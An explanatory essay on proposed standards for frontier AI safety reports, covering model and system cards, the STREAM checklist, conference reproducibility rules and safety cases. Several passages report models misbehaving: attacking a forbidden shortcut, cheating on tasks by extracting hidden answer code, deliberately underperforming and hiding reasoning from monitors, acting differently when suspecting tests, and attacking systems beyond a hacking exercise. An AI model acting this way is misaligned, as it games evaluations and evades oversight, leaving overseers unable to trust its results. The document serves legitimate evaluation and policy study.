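# What a complete frontier AI safety report should contain: the proposed standards and the disputes over them

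## What a frontier safety report is and who has proposed rules for it

A frontier safety report is a public document in which the developer of an advanced AI model describes the model's risks, the tests used to measure them and the protections around the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models. Companies usually publish the report when they release the model, under the title "model card" or "system card", and outsiders read it for evidence on whether the release was a sound decision. There is no common standard for what the report must contain, but several groups have proposed rules.

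### From model cards to system cards

The form of the frontier safety report comes from research on fairness. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a trained model attach a record of one to two pages. They had in mind commercial face-analysis systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem discovered only after the systems were in use. Their card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Above all, they wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. They wrote sample cards for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments.

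Mitchell and colleagues described their proposed list as "not intended to be complete or exhaustive", allowed companies to keep proprietary training techniques private, and conceded that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. Many developers disclosed much less than the list suggested. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that about 60% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had no card. In a sample of 378 cards, nearly all gave basic model details, but the sections on ethical considerations and caveats, the ones closest to a statement of risk, were almost empty.

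A statement of intended use covers much of what readers need to know about the risks of a smile detector. It covers much less for a model that writes software and answers questions on any subject, because the worst harms come from uses its developer did not intend. Reports on such models therefore came to cover what a malicious person could do with them, and also the filters, monitoring and access rules around them, which is why the word "system" fits. The names are still used loosely. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, treat "model cards", "system cards" and "safety cards" as names for one kind of document, and the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that "model card" was replaced with "system card" on a single page. The reports have also become much longer. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* puts the report that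 Anthropic published in April 2026 at 232 pages.

Company promises account for part of this growth. Most leading developers now have a safety framework, a standing policy that lists the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of danger and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic made a similar promise, with an exception for sensitive details. Both companies try to keep these promises through their system cards.

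### Inside one report: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the day of the model's release. OpenAI has kept editing it, and the change log had six entries by 29 September. One corrected health scores after OpenAI found a misconfigured test, one withdrew a confusing chart, and others added appendices on products that came out later. The log is followed by a seven-point safety overview, which OpenAI also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). Most of the points describe improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but one describes a decline in how much monitors catch when they read the model's written reasoning.

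The section on the model is brief. One sentence covers the training data, which OpenAI describes as diverse and filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The rest explains how reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, teaches the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The section doesn't state the model's size, list its data sources or give the amount of computing power used.

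Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, has its own section. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires protections for a model with Astra's hacking ability even when it is used only internally. OpenAI's own agents had also just attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI lists encryption of the stored model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job, and alignment tests before any internal use. It paused work that did not meet these conditions.

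The next tests cover everyday harms. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any structured test, including one set in a simulated office or an attack by hired specialists. OpenAI built its main benchmark from difficult real conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and it warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. Other tests cover users under 18, medical questions, self-harm and factual errors. Others measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its training to refuse. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, Astra refused 97.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8%. That gap overstates the progress because OpenAI's attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

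The alignment section covers whether the model stays within the limits set by its users and developer. In one test, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut next to extremely hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it thought it was being tested in 9.6% of the replays, against 2.8% for the older model, and good behaviour under suspected observation is weaker evidence of good behaviour in general. In the long monitoring section that follows, OpenAI reports that Astra can hide its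 reasoning from monitors better than its predecessor when instructed to.

The report also includes results from outside testers, which are sometimes less flattering than OpenAI's own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. It could not reach any real systems. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples contained remarks about being under evaluation, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

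Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. They matter most for the release because, under the framework, their results determine which protections the company must have in place. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each category has a High and a Critical level. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI ran four tests for this level and based each test's threshold on human experts' scores.

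| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold and treats Astra as High. The count depends on the last column, because Astra declined many of the questions on tacit knowledge and OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer. Without that rule, only two of the four tests would be above the threshold. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, uses the rule as an example of a value judgement that looks like a technical method. OpenAI chose to risk overstating the danger rather than risk missing it. She finds the choice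 defensible but objects that the card doesn't identify it as a choice.

The same problem is why elicitation belongs in these reports. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A poor score after weak elicitation shows little. For some of the biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse. OpenAI describes all its capability results as a lower bound.

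Astra is the first OpenAI model classified as Critical in cybersecurity. A model can meet that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra build a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but recorded no success against a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports both findings without discussing the difference, and its classification seems to rest mainly on its own trials. It does not name the products because the flaws may still be open.

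The safeguards section starts with threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how, and which model capability would help them. For biology, these include a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one. For cybersecurity, they include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into the financial system. OpenAI also considers the possibility that the model takes harmful action on its own. Astra's safeguards, the measures meant to make these outcomes less likely, include training to refuse, automatic classifiers that block dangerous answers, account bans, and a programme that gives vetted security professionals wider access. Four private firms tried to break these protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find some, and it then added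 fixes for them.

The release decision takes up little space. OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's judgement that the protections were sufficient. Outside readers see the conclusion and much of the evidence, but not the internal report.

Other developers arrange the material differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with the tests under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and judges the model's risk partly by comparison with an earlier, more capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two versions with different safeguards.

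### What "complete" could mean

People who call a safety report incomplete may mean any of four things. The simplest is that a required item is missing. The Astra card does well on training data by that test because it has a section with that heading, though the section is only one sentence long.

A stricter reader wants enough detail to check the results. For the biology tests, some of that detail is published, including the number of questions, the origin of the thresholds and the treatment of refusals. But some of the question sets are private, and OpenAI shares its detailed attack scenarios only with selected third parties because, it says, publishing them could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not allow full replication.

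A report can also be called complete if its conclusion follows from its evidence. This standard is harder to meet, and a checklist cannot show whether a report meets it. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than its predecessor but that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. It released the model because it regards good underlying behaviour as the main protection. Apollo's doubts about what good behaviour in tests can prove apply directly to OpenAI's argument. Martino Lena thinks better methods alone cannot solve this kind of problem, because they do not determine what should count as harmful or as a good evaluation.

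Completeness can also mean covering every relevant risk, but that depends on who decides which risks are relevant. Cybersecurity is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 names chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment as the areas the company tested under its own framework. None of the Astra card's ten main sections covers energy use or the people who label training data, which some critics would consider a serious omission.

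### Five views on what to require

The main proposals emphasise different parts of this problem. McCaslin and her co-authors hold that a report must let outsiders check each dangerous-capability test, and their STREAM standard is a checklist for doing so. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, favour the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Stanford-led team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index wants disclosure on data, labour, energy and everyday harms as well as on catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Apollo Research have pressed for scrutiny of models before release, which leads to the view that reporting should follow a company's models over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers shared guidance that leaves developers room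 for judgement. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also leaves them some room, and Martino Lena objects that it lets them decide what counts as relevant.

A person can consistently hold several of these views at once. Eight people wrote STREAM, including staff of METR, GovAI, Stanford and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also tested Astra for OpenAI. They consulted experts from AI companies. One of the eight, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, had earlier co-written a proposal for "Foundation Model Transparency Reports".

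## First view: a report must let outsiders check each dangerous-capability test

A developer that publishes a dangerous-capability score usually wants readers to draw a conclusion from it, for example that the model gives novices no real help with biological weapons. To judge whether the score supports that conclusion, readers also need to know how hard the questions were, who marked the answers, what tools the model had and how well people do on the same test. Supporters of the first view want developers to publish this information for every test that bears on the conclusion. Their most detailed account of what to include is STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025.

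McCaslin and her co-authors argue that AI companies describe their safety work as science and lay out their reports like scientific papers, but often leave out the details other scientists would need to find mistakes. Some results come from private tests with very little documentation, and others from published benchmarks that the company has changed without clearly explaining how. A reader then can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. They think these omissions can lead to too much caution as well as too little, because governments need the missing details both to dismiss false alarms and to recognise real ones.

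They also cite cases from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data on its medicine Vioxx for five years while patients went on taking it. In both cases the company that profited from a good result also controlled the evidence. The same is true of most dangerous-capability tests, even if AI developers commit no fraud.

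### How the checklist works

STREAM grew out of a list that Luca Righetti of GovAI had written for analysing companies' reports on weapons-related tests. Its three lead authors expanded that list separately, merged their drafts and asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real reports, and the authors clarified the wording after their feedback.

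The first version has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat a test relates to (three criteria), how the developer built and marked the test (nine), elicitation (three), the model's results (three), comparison with people or another baseline (five), and interpretation (five). Some criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 can apply to any one test. For example, a report should give details about the experts if experts marked the test, or about the AI model if another model marked it.

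Each criterion has a "minimum" level, which earns half a point, and a "full credit" level, which earns one. For the number of questions, the minimum is to report how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how the developer chose the part. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion. They kept the half point to recognize developers who make an honest but incomplete effort.

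By design, STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and gives credit only for information in the report itself. A developer that uses a published benchmark must therefore repeat the human scores from the original paper. STREAM also grades the quality of the reporting rather than the quality of the test, so a developer can earn full marks for a poor test by describing it well enough for readers to see that it is poor. For this reason, the authors warn against using a STREAM grade to judge whether a model is safe.

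McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers should leave out details that would help an attacker, and they allow two ways of doing so. The first is redaction. Their sample test question blacks out the pathogen's name and the protocol steps but shows the approximate length of each missing passage, so a reader can judge how much detail the test demands. The second is attestation, in which the developer shows the withheld material to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. The developer then loses no credit for the omission.

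Companies might also object to the work involved, since they often run these tests under severe time pressure. STREAM argues that many criteria take only a few sentences, that a developer can describe its threat models once for all its tests, and that the three-page template might save time. This is convincing for facts the developer already has, such as the number of questions, but less convincing for a human baseline. In one of STREAM's invented samples, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, or up to $24,000 before bonuses for a single test. A developer can still get full credit without a baseline if it explains in some detail why it couldn't run one and gives readers another point of comparison.

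Superficial compliance is harder to prevent. McCaslin and colleagues tried to rule out empty answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, they ask about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions, rather than whether the report describes how the developer built the test. But several criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a developer departs from the test designer's recommended method. If the developer doesn't mention the departure, a reader may never learn that the criterion applied. They admit that outsiders often won't be able to see this kind of failure and that it may not affect a report's grade.

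### One test in six steps

The sample texts in STREAM are fictional and describe several tests, but together they show how the list would apply to one score. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen if the group had no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The developer believes such groups mostly fail because they lack practical laboratory skill. It therefore gives the model multiple-choice questions about experiments that have gone wrong.

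The first category requires the developer to explain this reasoning and state what each score would mean. In the STREAM sample, people with undergraduate science training score 60%, and the developer uses that as its rule-out threshold. Picking an answer from a list is much easier than rescuing an experiment in a real laboratory, so a model that can't match these novices almost certainly lacks the laboratory skill. A score of 60% or more counts as minor evidence of danger and obliges the developer to test further. The developer registers this rule with an outside party before running the test and concedes that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that an attacker probably wouldn't use.

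The second category covers the questions and the marking. For a multiple-choice test, the main issue is whether the answer key is right. Open-ended answers require more explanation. If experts mark them, the developer must report the experts' qualifications and how often they agreed. If an AI model marks them, the developer must name the model and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts. This matters because researchers have found that models sometimes favour answers from their own model family.

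Next, under elicitation, the developer identifies the version of the model it tested, says whether the public will get the same version, and lists the prompts, tools, time limits and active safeguards. These conditions can decide the result. In another of STREAM's samples, a fictional model averages 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%), which would rule the capability out against a threshold of 60%. When the developer gives the same model additional supporting software, more computing time and five attempts at each question, counting only the best, the average rises to 63.7% (58.9% to 68.5%), and the developer can no longer rule the capability out. The fourth category, on results, exists so that readers see both figures, along with the uncertainty and the number of runs.

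The fifth category is baselines. The threshold in this example is a human score, so it depends on who took the test and under what conditions. If the novices had little time or no reason to try, the threshold will be too low and a harmless model may look dangerous. It will be too high if they were more skilled than the attackers in the threat model, and a dangerous model may then score below it. STREAM therefore requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited and motivated them, and what resources they could use.

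The last category covers the developer's conclusions. The report must explain how much each test contributed to them, what results would have changed the developer's mind, how the model might improve over the next few months, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. In the sample text, three of the eight members of the safety team object to the risk rating, an outside panel splits two to one, and the company publishes both disagreements. Few companies are likely to be so open, since critics and plaintiffs could use such a report against them, but outsiders would learn more from it than from a more precise test score.

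### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, soon applied its list in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what companies did without the list and doesn't measure compliance.

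For most of the tests, two of the three authors separately graded the report against each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the grades to the companies for comment. Because time was short, only one person did the first grading of the Gemini report.

The o3 report did best on questions about laboratory protocols, where it met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partially. On long-form questions about biological risk, it met 8 of 22. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. If one takes the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partially met, eight of them fully. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence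 intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for theirs but no labelled confidence intervals.

The virology test is also their best evidence that such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no more dangerous in this respect. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling that hid a real improvement. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and it hadn't ignored SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after the o3 report came out. But readers had no indication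 of how much the format could affect the result.

Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then appeared to beat the experts on three of the six tests and to come close on the other three. But the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than Gemini had, as Reed and colleagues mention in a note under the chart. One of the six comparisons therefore exaggerates the model's ability, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to fill in a missing baseline later, even when they know the subject well.

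None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discuss three: a sample question from each test, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The lack of sample questions was most serious for private tests. Anthropic used a set of 33 questions on biological weapons that no outsider could see, and didn't make clear in its description whether they called for simple recall or for planning.

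Companies have a reason to keep such questions private. If a test appears online, it may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Reed and colleagues reply that a single example, redacted if necessary, gives away very little. That seems right, but one example only shows readers what kind of test it is, without letting them check the answer key or run the test again.

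The study is small, and its authors graded companies against criteria they had helped write. They acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently and that three reports from one season may not represent the industry. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### What has changed in newer reports

The biology section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card supports that impression. OpenAI says it now uses SecureBio's harder format for the virology test, and it explains who wrote the questions and where its 31% threshold comes from. SecureBio had tested 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. For two other tests, OpenAI gives the number of scientists behind the human baseline, 19 for one and 12 for the other. It also says that two of its four tests may have become too easy and that it may retire them. The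 card still falls short of what STREAM would require, for instance because it describes a typical virology question without printing one.

Newer models also cause problems that the 2025 checklist covers only partly, such as refusing to answer questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which lifted Astra above the threshold on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. Astra's scores with and without this rule imply that it declined or only partly answered 16 of the 60 questions. The rule also makes successive models harder to compare, because training a new model to refuse more raises its adjusted score even if it knows no more than the old one. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to increased refusals.

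STREAM requires developers to disclose how far refusals affected a test, and OpenAI largely does so by reporting two sets of scores. Martino Lena, who objected that OpenAI didn't present its rule as a value judgement, wants to go further. She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers must make such judgements. Each company would have to show where its decisions fall on that list, and the AI Office could then compare companies and challenge their choices.

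Cheating is a similar problem with larger effects. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its software task suite. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

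METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, and under that rule Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest and most informative tasks then had no data at all. The same three options exist for refusals:

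| Treatment of the disputed attempts | Sol's time horizon, as METR measured it (cheating) | Astra's tacit-knowledge score, from OpenAI's figures (refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 63.33% |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | 90.00% |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | About 86% |

The last figure in the table is calculated from OpenAI's two scores. It is above the 80% threshold, so OpenAI's conclusion for this test doesn't depend on the generous rule and holds unless one assumes the model didn't know the answer to any question it refused. Sol's result is much less stable, and METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. SecureBio leaves out refused questions when it scores its virology test. Two careful testers can therefore publish different numbers for the same model on much the same questions, and readers need to know the scoring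 rule to interpret either number.

STREAM's scoring criteria would cover such an unusual rule in general terms, but none of them mentions cheating. METR's post suggests that a specific criterion could require the tester's definition of cheating, how often it happened, and the result under each way of counting it. The post also shows why STREAM has a category for interpretation. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, mainly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR explains this, readers can see that the time horizon did little to support the conclusion. The post also discloses that OpenAI had to approve it before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

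Leaked test items have also become a practical problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI doubts that score because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI has since made a new version from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. New tests solve the problem for a while, but outsiders can't check them until someone publishes them, and once they are public, later models may train on them. Neither STREAM nor its critics offer a complete solution. Attestation is probably the best available compromise, because a trusted third party can inspect the questions without making them public.

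The model may also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly tried to underperform, though it did not find Astra doing this without instructions. A low score can rule out a capability only if the model was trying to do well, and STREAM has no criterion for reporting evidence of this.

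### The software around the model

Test results can also change with the scaffold, a program developers often use to give the model its prompts and tools, which may also divide the work among several copies of the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and with three kinds of scaffold. He used four benchmarks of everyday safety, including one for social bias and one for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He registered his plan in advance and scored about 60,000 responses.

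Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, called map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, gives each piece to a separate copy of the model and then combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, mostly because the software dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so most of the copies were answering an open-ended question. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and found that scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. He scored the two formats by different methods, so the gap reflects the scoring as well as the format and doesn't show that the models became more or less safe.

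The averages also hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold will affect two models the same way. Gringras concludes that companies need to test each configuration they intend to use.

This is good evidence for the parts of STREAM that deal with question formats, scaffolds and alternative test conditions. It also suggests an addition, because STREAM covers whether the tested model is the one the public will use, but not whether the surrounding software is the same. The evidence is limited because Gringras studied bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, not weapons or hacking, and he leaves open whether tests for catastrophic risks are equally sensitive. He also built most of his test software with the help of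 Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models. The main result for map-reduce holds without that model, but he still wants an independent team to repeat the work.

### Beyond benchmarks

McCaslin and colleagues expected that others could extend STREAM to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement fairly easily, and for benchmarks they are probably right. ExploitBench, for example, awards partial credit for up to 16 steps towards a working attack, combines five attempts and gives full credit if any one of them succeeds completely. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra could break each target at least once in five tries, not that it succeeds every time. A report that met STREAM's existing criteria on scoring, number of runs and choice of statistic would make this clear.

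However, benchmarks were not the most important factor in OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The most striking evidence was a browser attack that Astra built while OpenAI's experts watched. Such a demonstration has no list of questions, average score or human baseline, so a useful report on it would cover how many targets the experts tried, how they chose them, how much help they gave Astra and which attempts failed.

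Biology is moving in the same direction. OpenAI writes that further laboratory studies could still change its view that Astra belongs at the High level. In these human uplift studies, researchers compare people who attempt a task with an AI model's help to people who attempt it without. STREAM's first version offers only preliminary advice on such studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. A study lasting a few days may not show what a novice could learn in several months. Researchers also can't ethically ask participants to make a real pathogen, so they use a harmless substitute that may be easier or harder to produce. And they must choose between studying one step closely and studying the whole process more loosely. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers explain how they designed the task and borrow from established rules for clinical trials, such as CONSORT.

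These gaps matter because many benchmarks are becoming so easy that they can't distinguish one frontier model from another. If companies respond by relying more on expert demonstrations and uplift studies, a checklist for benchmarks will cover less of the evidence behind their decisions.

### Reproducibility as a condition of publication

STREAM is voluntary. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and two colleagues at Oxford (2026) look for a way to enforce similar rules. NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, already asks authors to complete a checklist on whether others could reproduce their work. The researchers argue that safety claims about frontier models get the weakest checks of all, which they call an "evidential inversion". A typical paper on image recognition comes with its code and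 test data, while a claim that a model is safe enough to release may come with only a summary.

Under their proposal, authors would list each claim their paper makes that a frontier model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. For each claim, they would state which version of the model they tested, the test conditions, and what another researcher would need to check the result. A paper that only reports a benchmark score would be exempt, unless its authors use the score to argue for a decision.

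Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for sensitive evidence. Normally, authors would publish everything needed to repeat the test. If publication would be dangerous, they could show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, who would publish a statement on whether it was adequate. If not even a panel could see it, the authors could still mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. This last rule is stricter than STREAM, under which a developer that shows its evidence to nobody loses credit on the relevant criteria but does not have to weaken its conclusion.

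They suggest a gradual start. In the first year, authors would be given five additional questions, but most would need to answer only the first, which is whether the paper makes such a claim. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review the confidential evidence for at most five papers. Public labels and penalties would follow in the third year. They recognise that few people are qualified to sit on the panel and that many of them have ties to the companies, so they would limit membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes. Members would have to withdraw from any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years.

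The main objection is that companies could stop submitting this work to conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues think that companies value the credibility of peer review, and that readers could learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to allow even confidential review. The first point is plausible for research papers, but the claims that accompany a release usually appear in system cards, which don't go through a conference. The proposal could improve the published research that those cards cite. It would not have applied to the Astra card, which OpenAI published on its own website.

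## Second view: a report must argue that the model is safe enough

Under the Oxford proposal, authors would list each claim that a model is safe enough, along with what another researcher would need to check it. A reader could check everything on that list and still not understand why the results together justified a release. Supporters of the second view want the developer to explain this in writing, as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. STREAM's criteria on interpretation have a similar purpose, but they apply to one test at a time.

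Critics of current reports often complain that many developers state conclusions their evidence doesn't support. This is hard to prove or disprove, because few developers explain how they got from the evidence to the conclusion. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies they studied in 2025 had said what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Those companies may well have been right, but an outsider couldn't retrace their reasoning.

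### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that they were safe by following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules didn't make companies think through everything that could go wrong. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in 1988, led Britain to adopt safety case regulations for offshore installations in 1992. Nuclear and rail regulators must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys, and aerospace companies and makers of autonomous vehicles also use them.

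In all these industries the burden of proof falls on the company, and reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective sets how safe the system must be. In their sketch for a frontier model, the developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and how much its abilities might improve with better software around it. Once those conditions no longer hold, the developer has to write a new case.

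A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system and also has to defend the framework. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because it scored below the framework's threshold, the case must explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits frontier AI because regulators don't yet know which precautions work, developers know much more than regulators do, and only a few wealthy companies would have to comply. They acknowledge that a safety case can be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to examine than a simple rule, and that whether it passes depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries think they do.

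### One argument from top to bottom

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute, shows what such an argument could look like for hacking. It uses an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

The argument starts with the main claim, that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and splits it into one claim about familiar kinds of attack and another about kinds that nobody has seen yet. For familiar attacks, the developer identifies the threat models and tests at least the easiest ones, because an AI model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. In one threat model, a person with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical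 national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Nobody can test that claim on a real power grid, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. It also measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises with nothing but an internet search, and uses the apprentices' score as the threshold. The main steps, with the evidence and the doubts that Goemans and colleagues attach to them, are these:

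| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the threat models that matter | Work by outside authorities, or their review of the developer's own | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The exercises and thresholds are a fair substitute for real attacks | Trials with people of different skill levels, expert estimates | The developer may choose exercises its model does badly on |
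| The model scored below the threshold | Test results, with independent review | Errors in running or interpreting the test |
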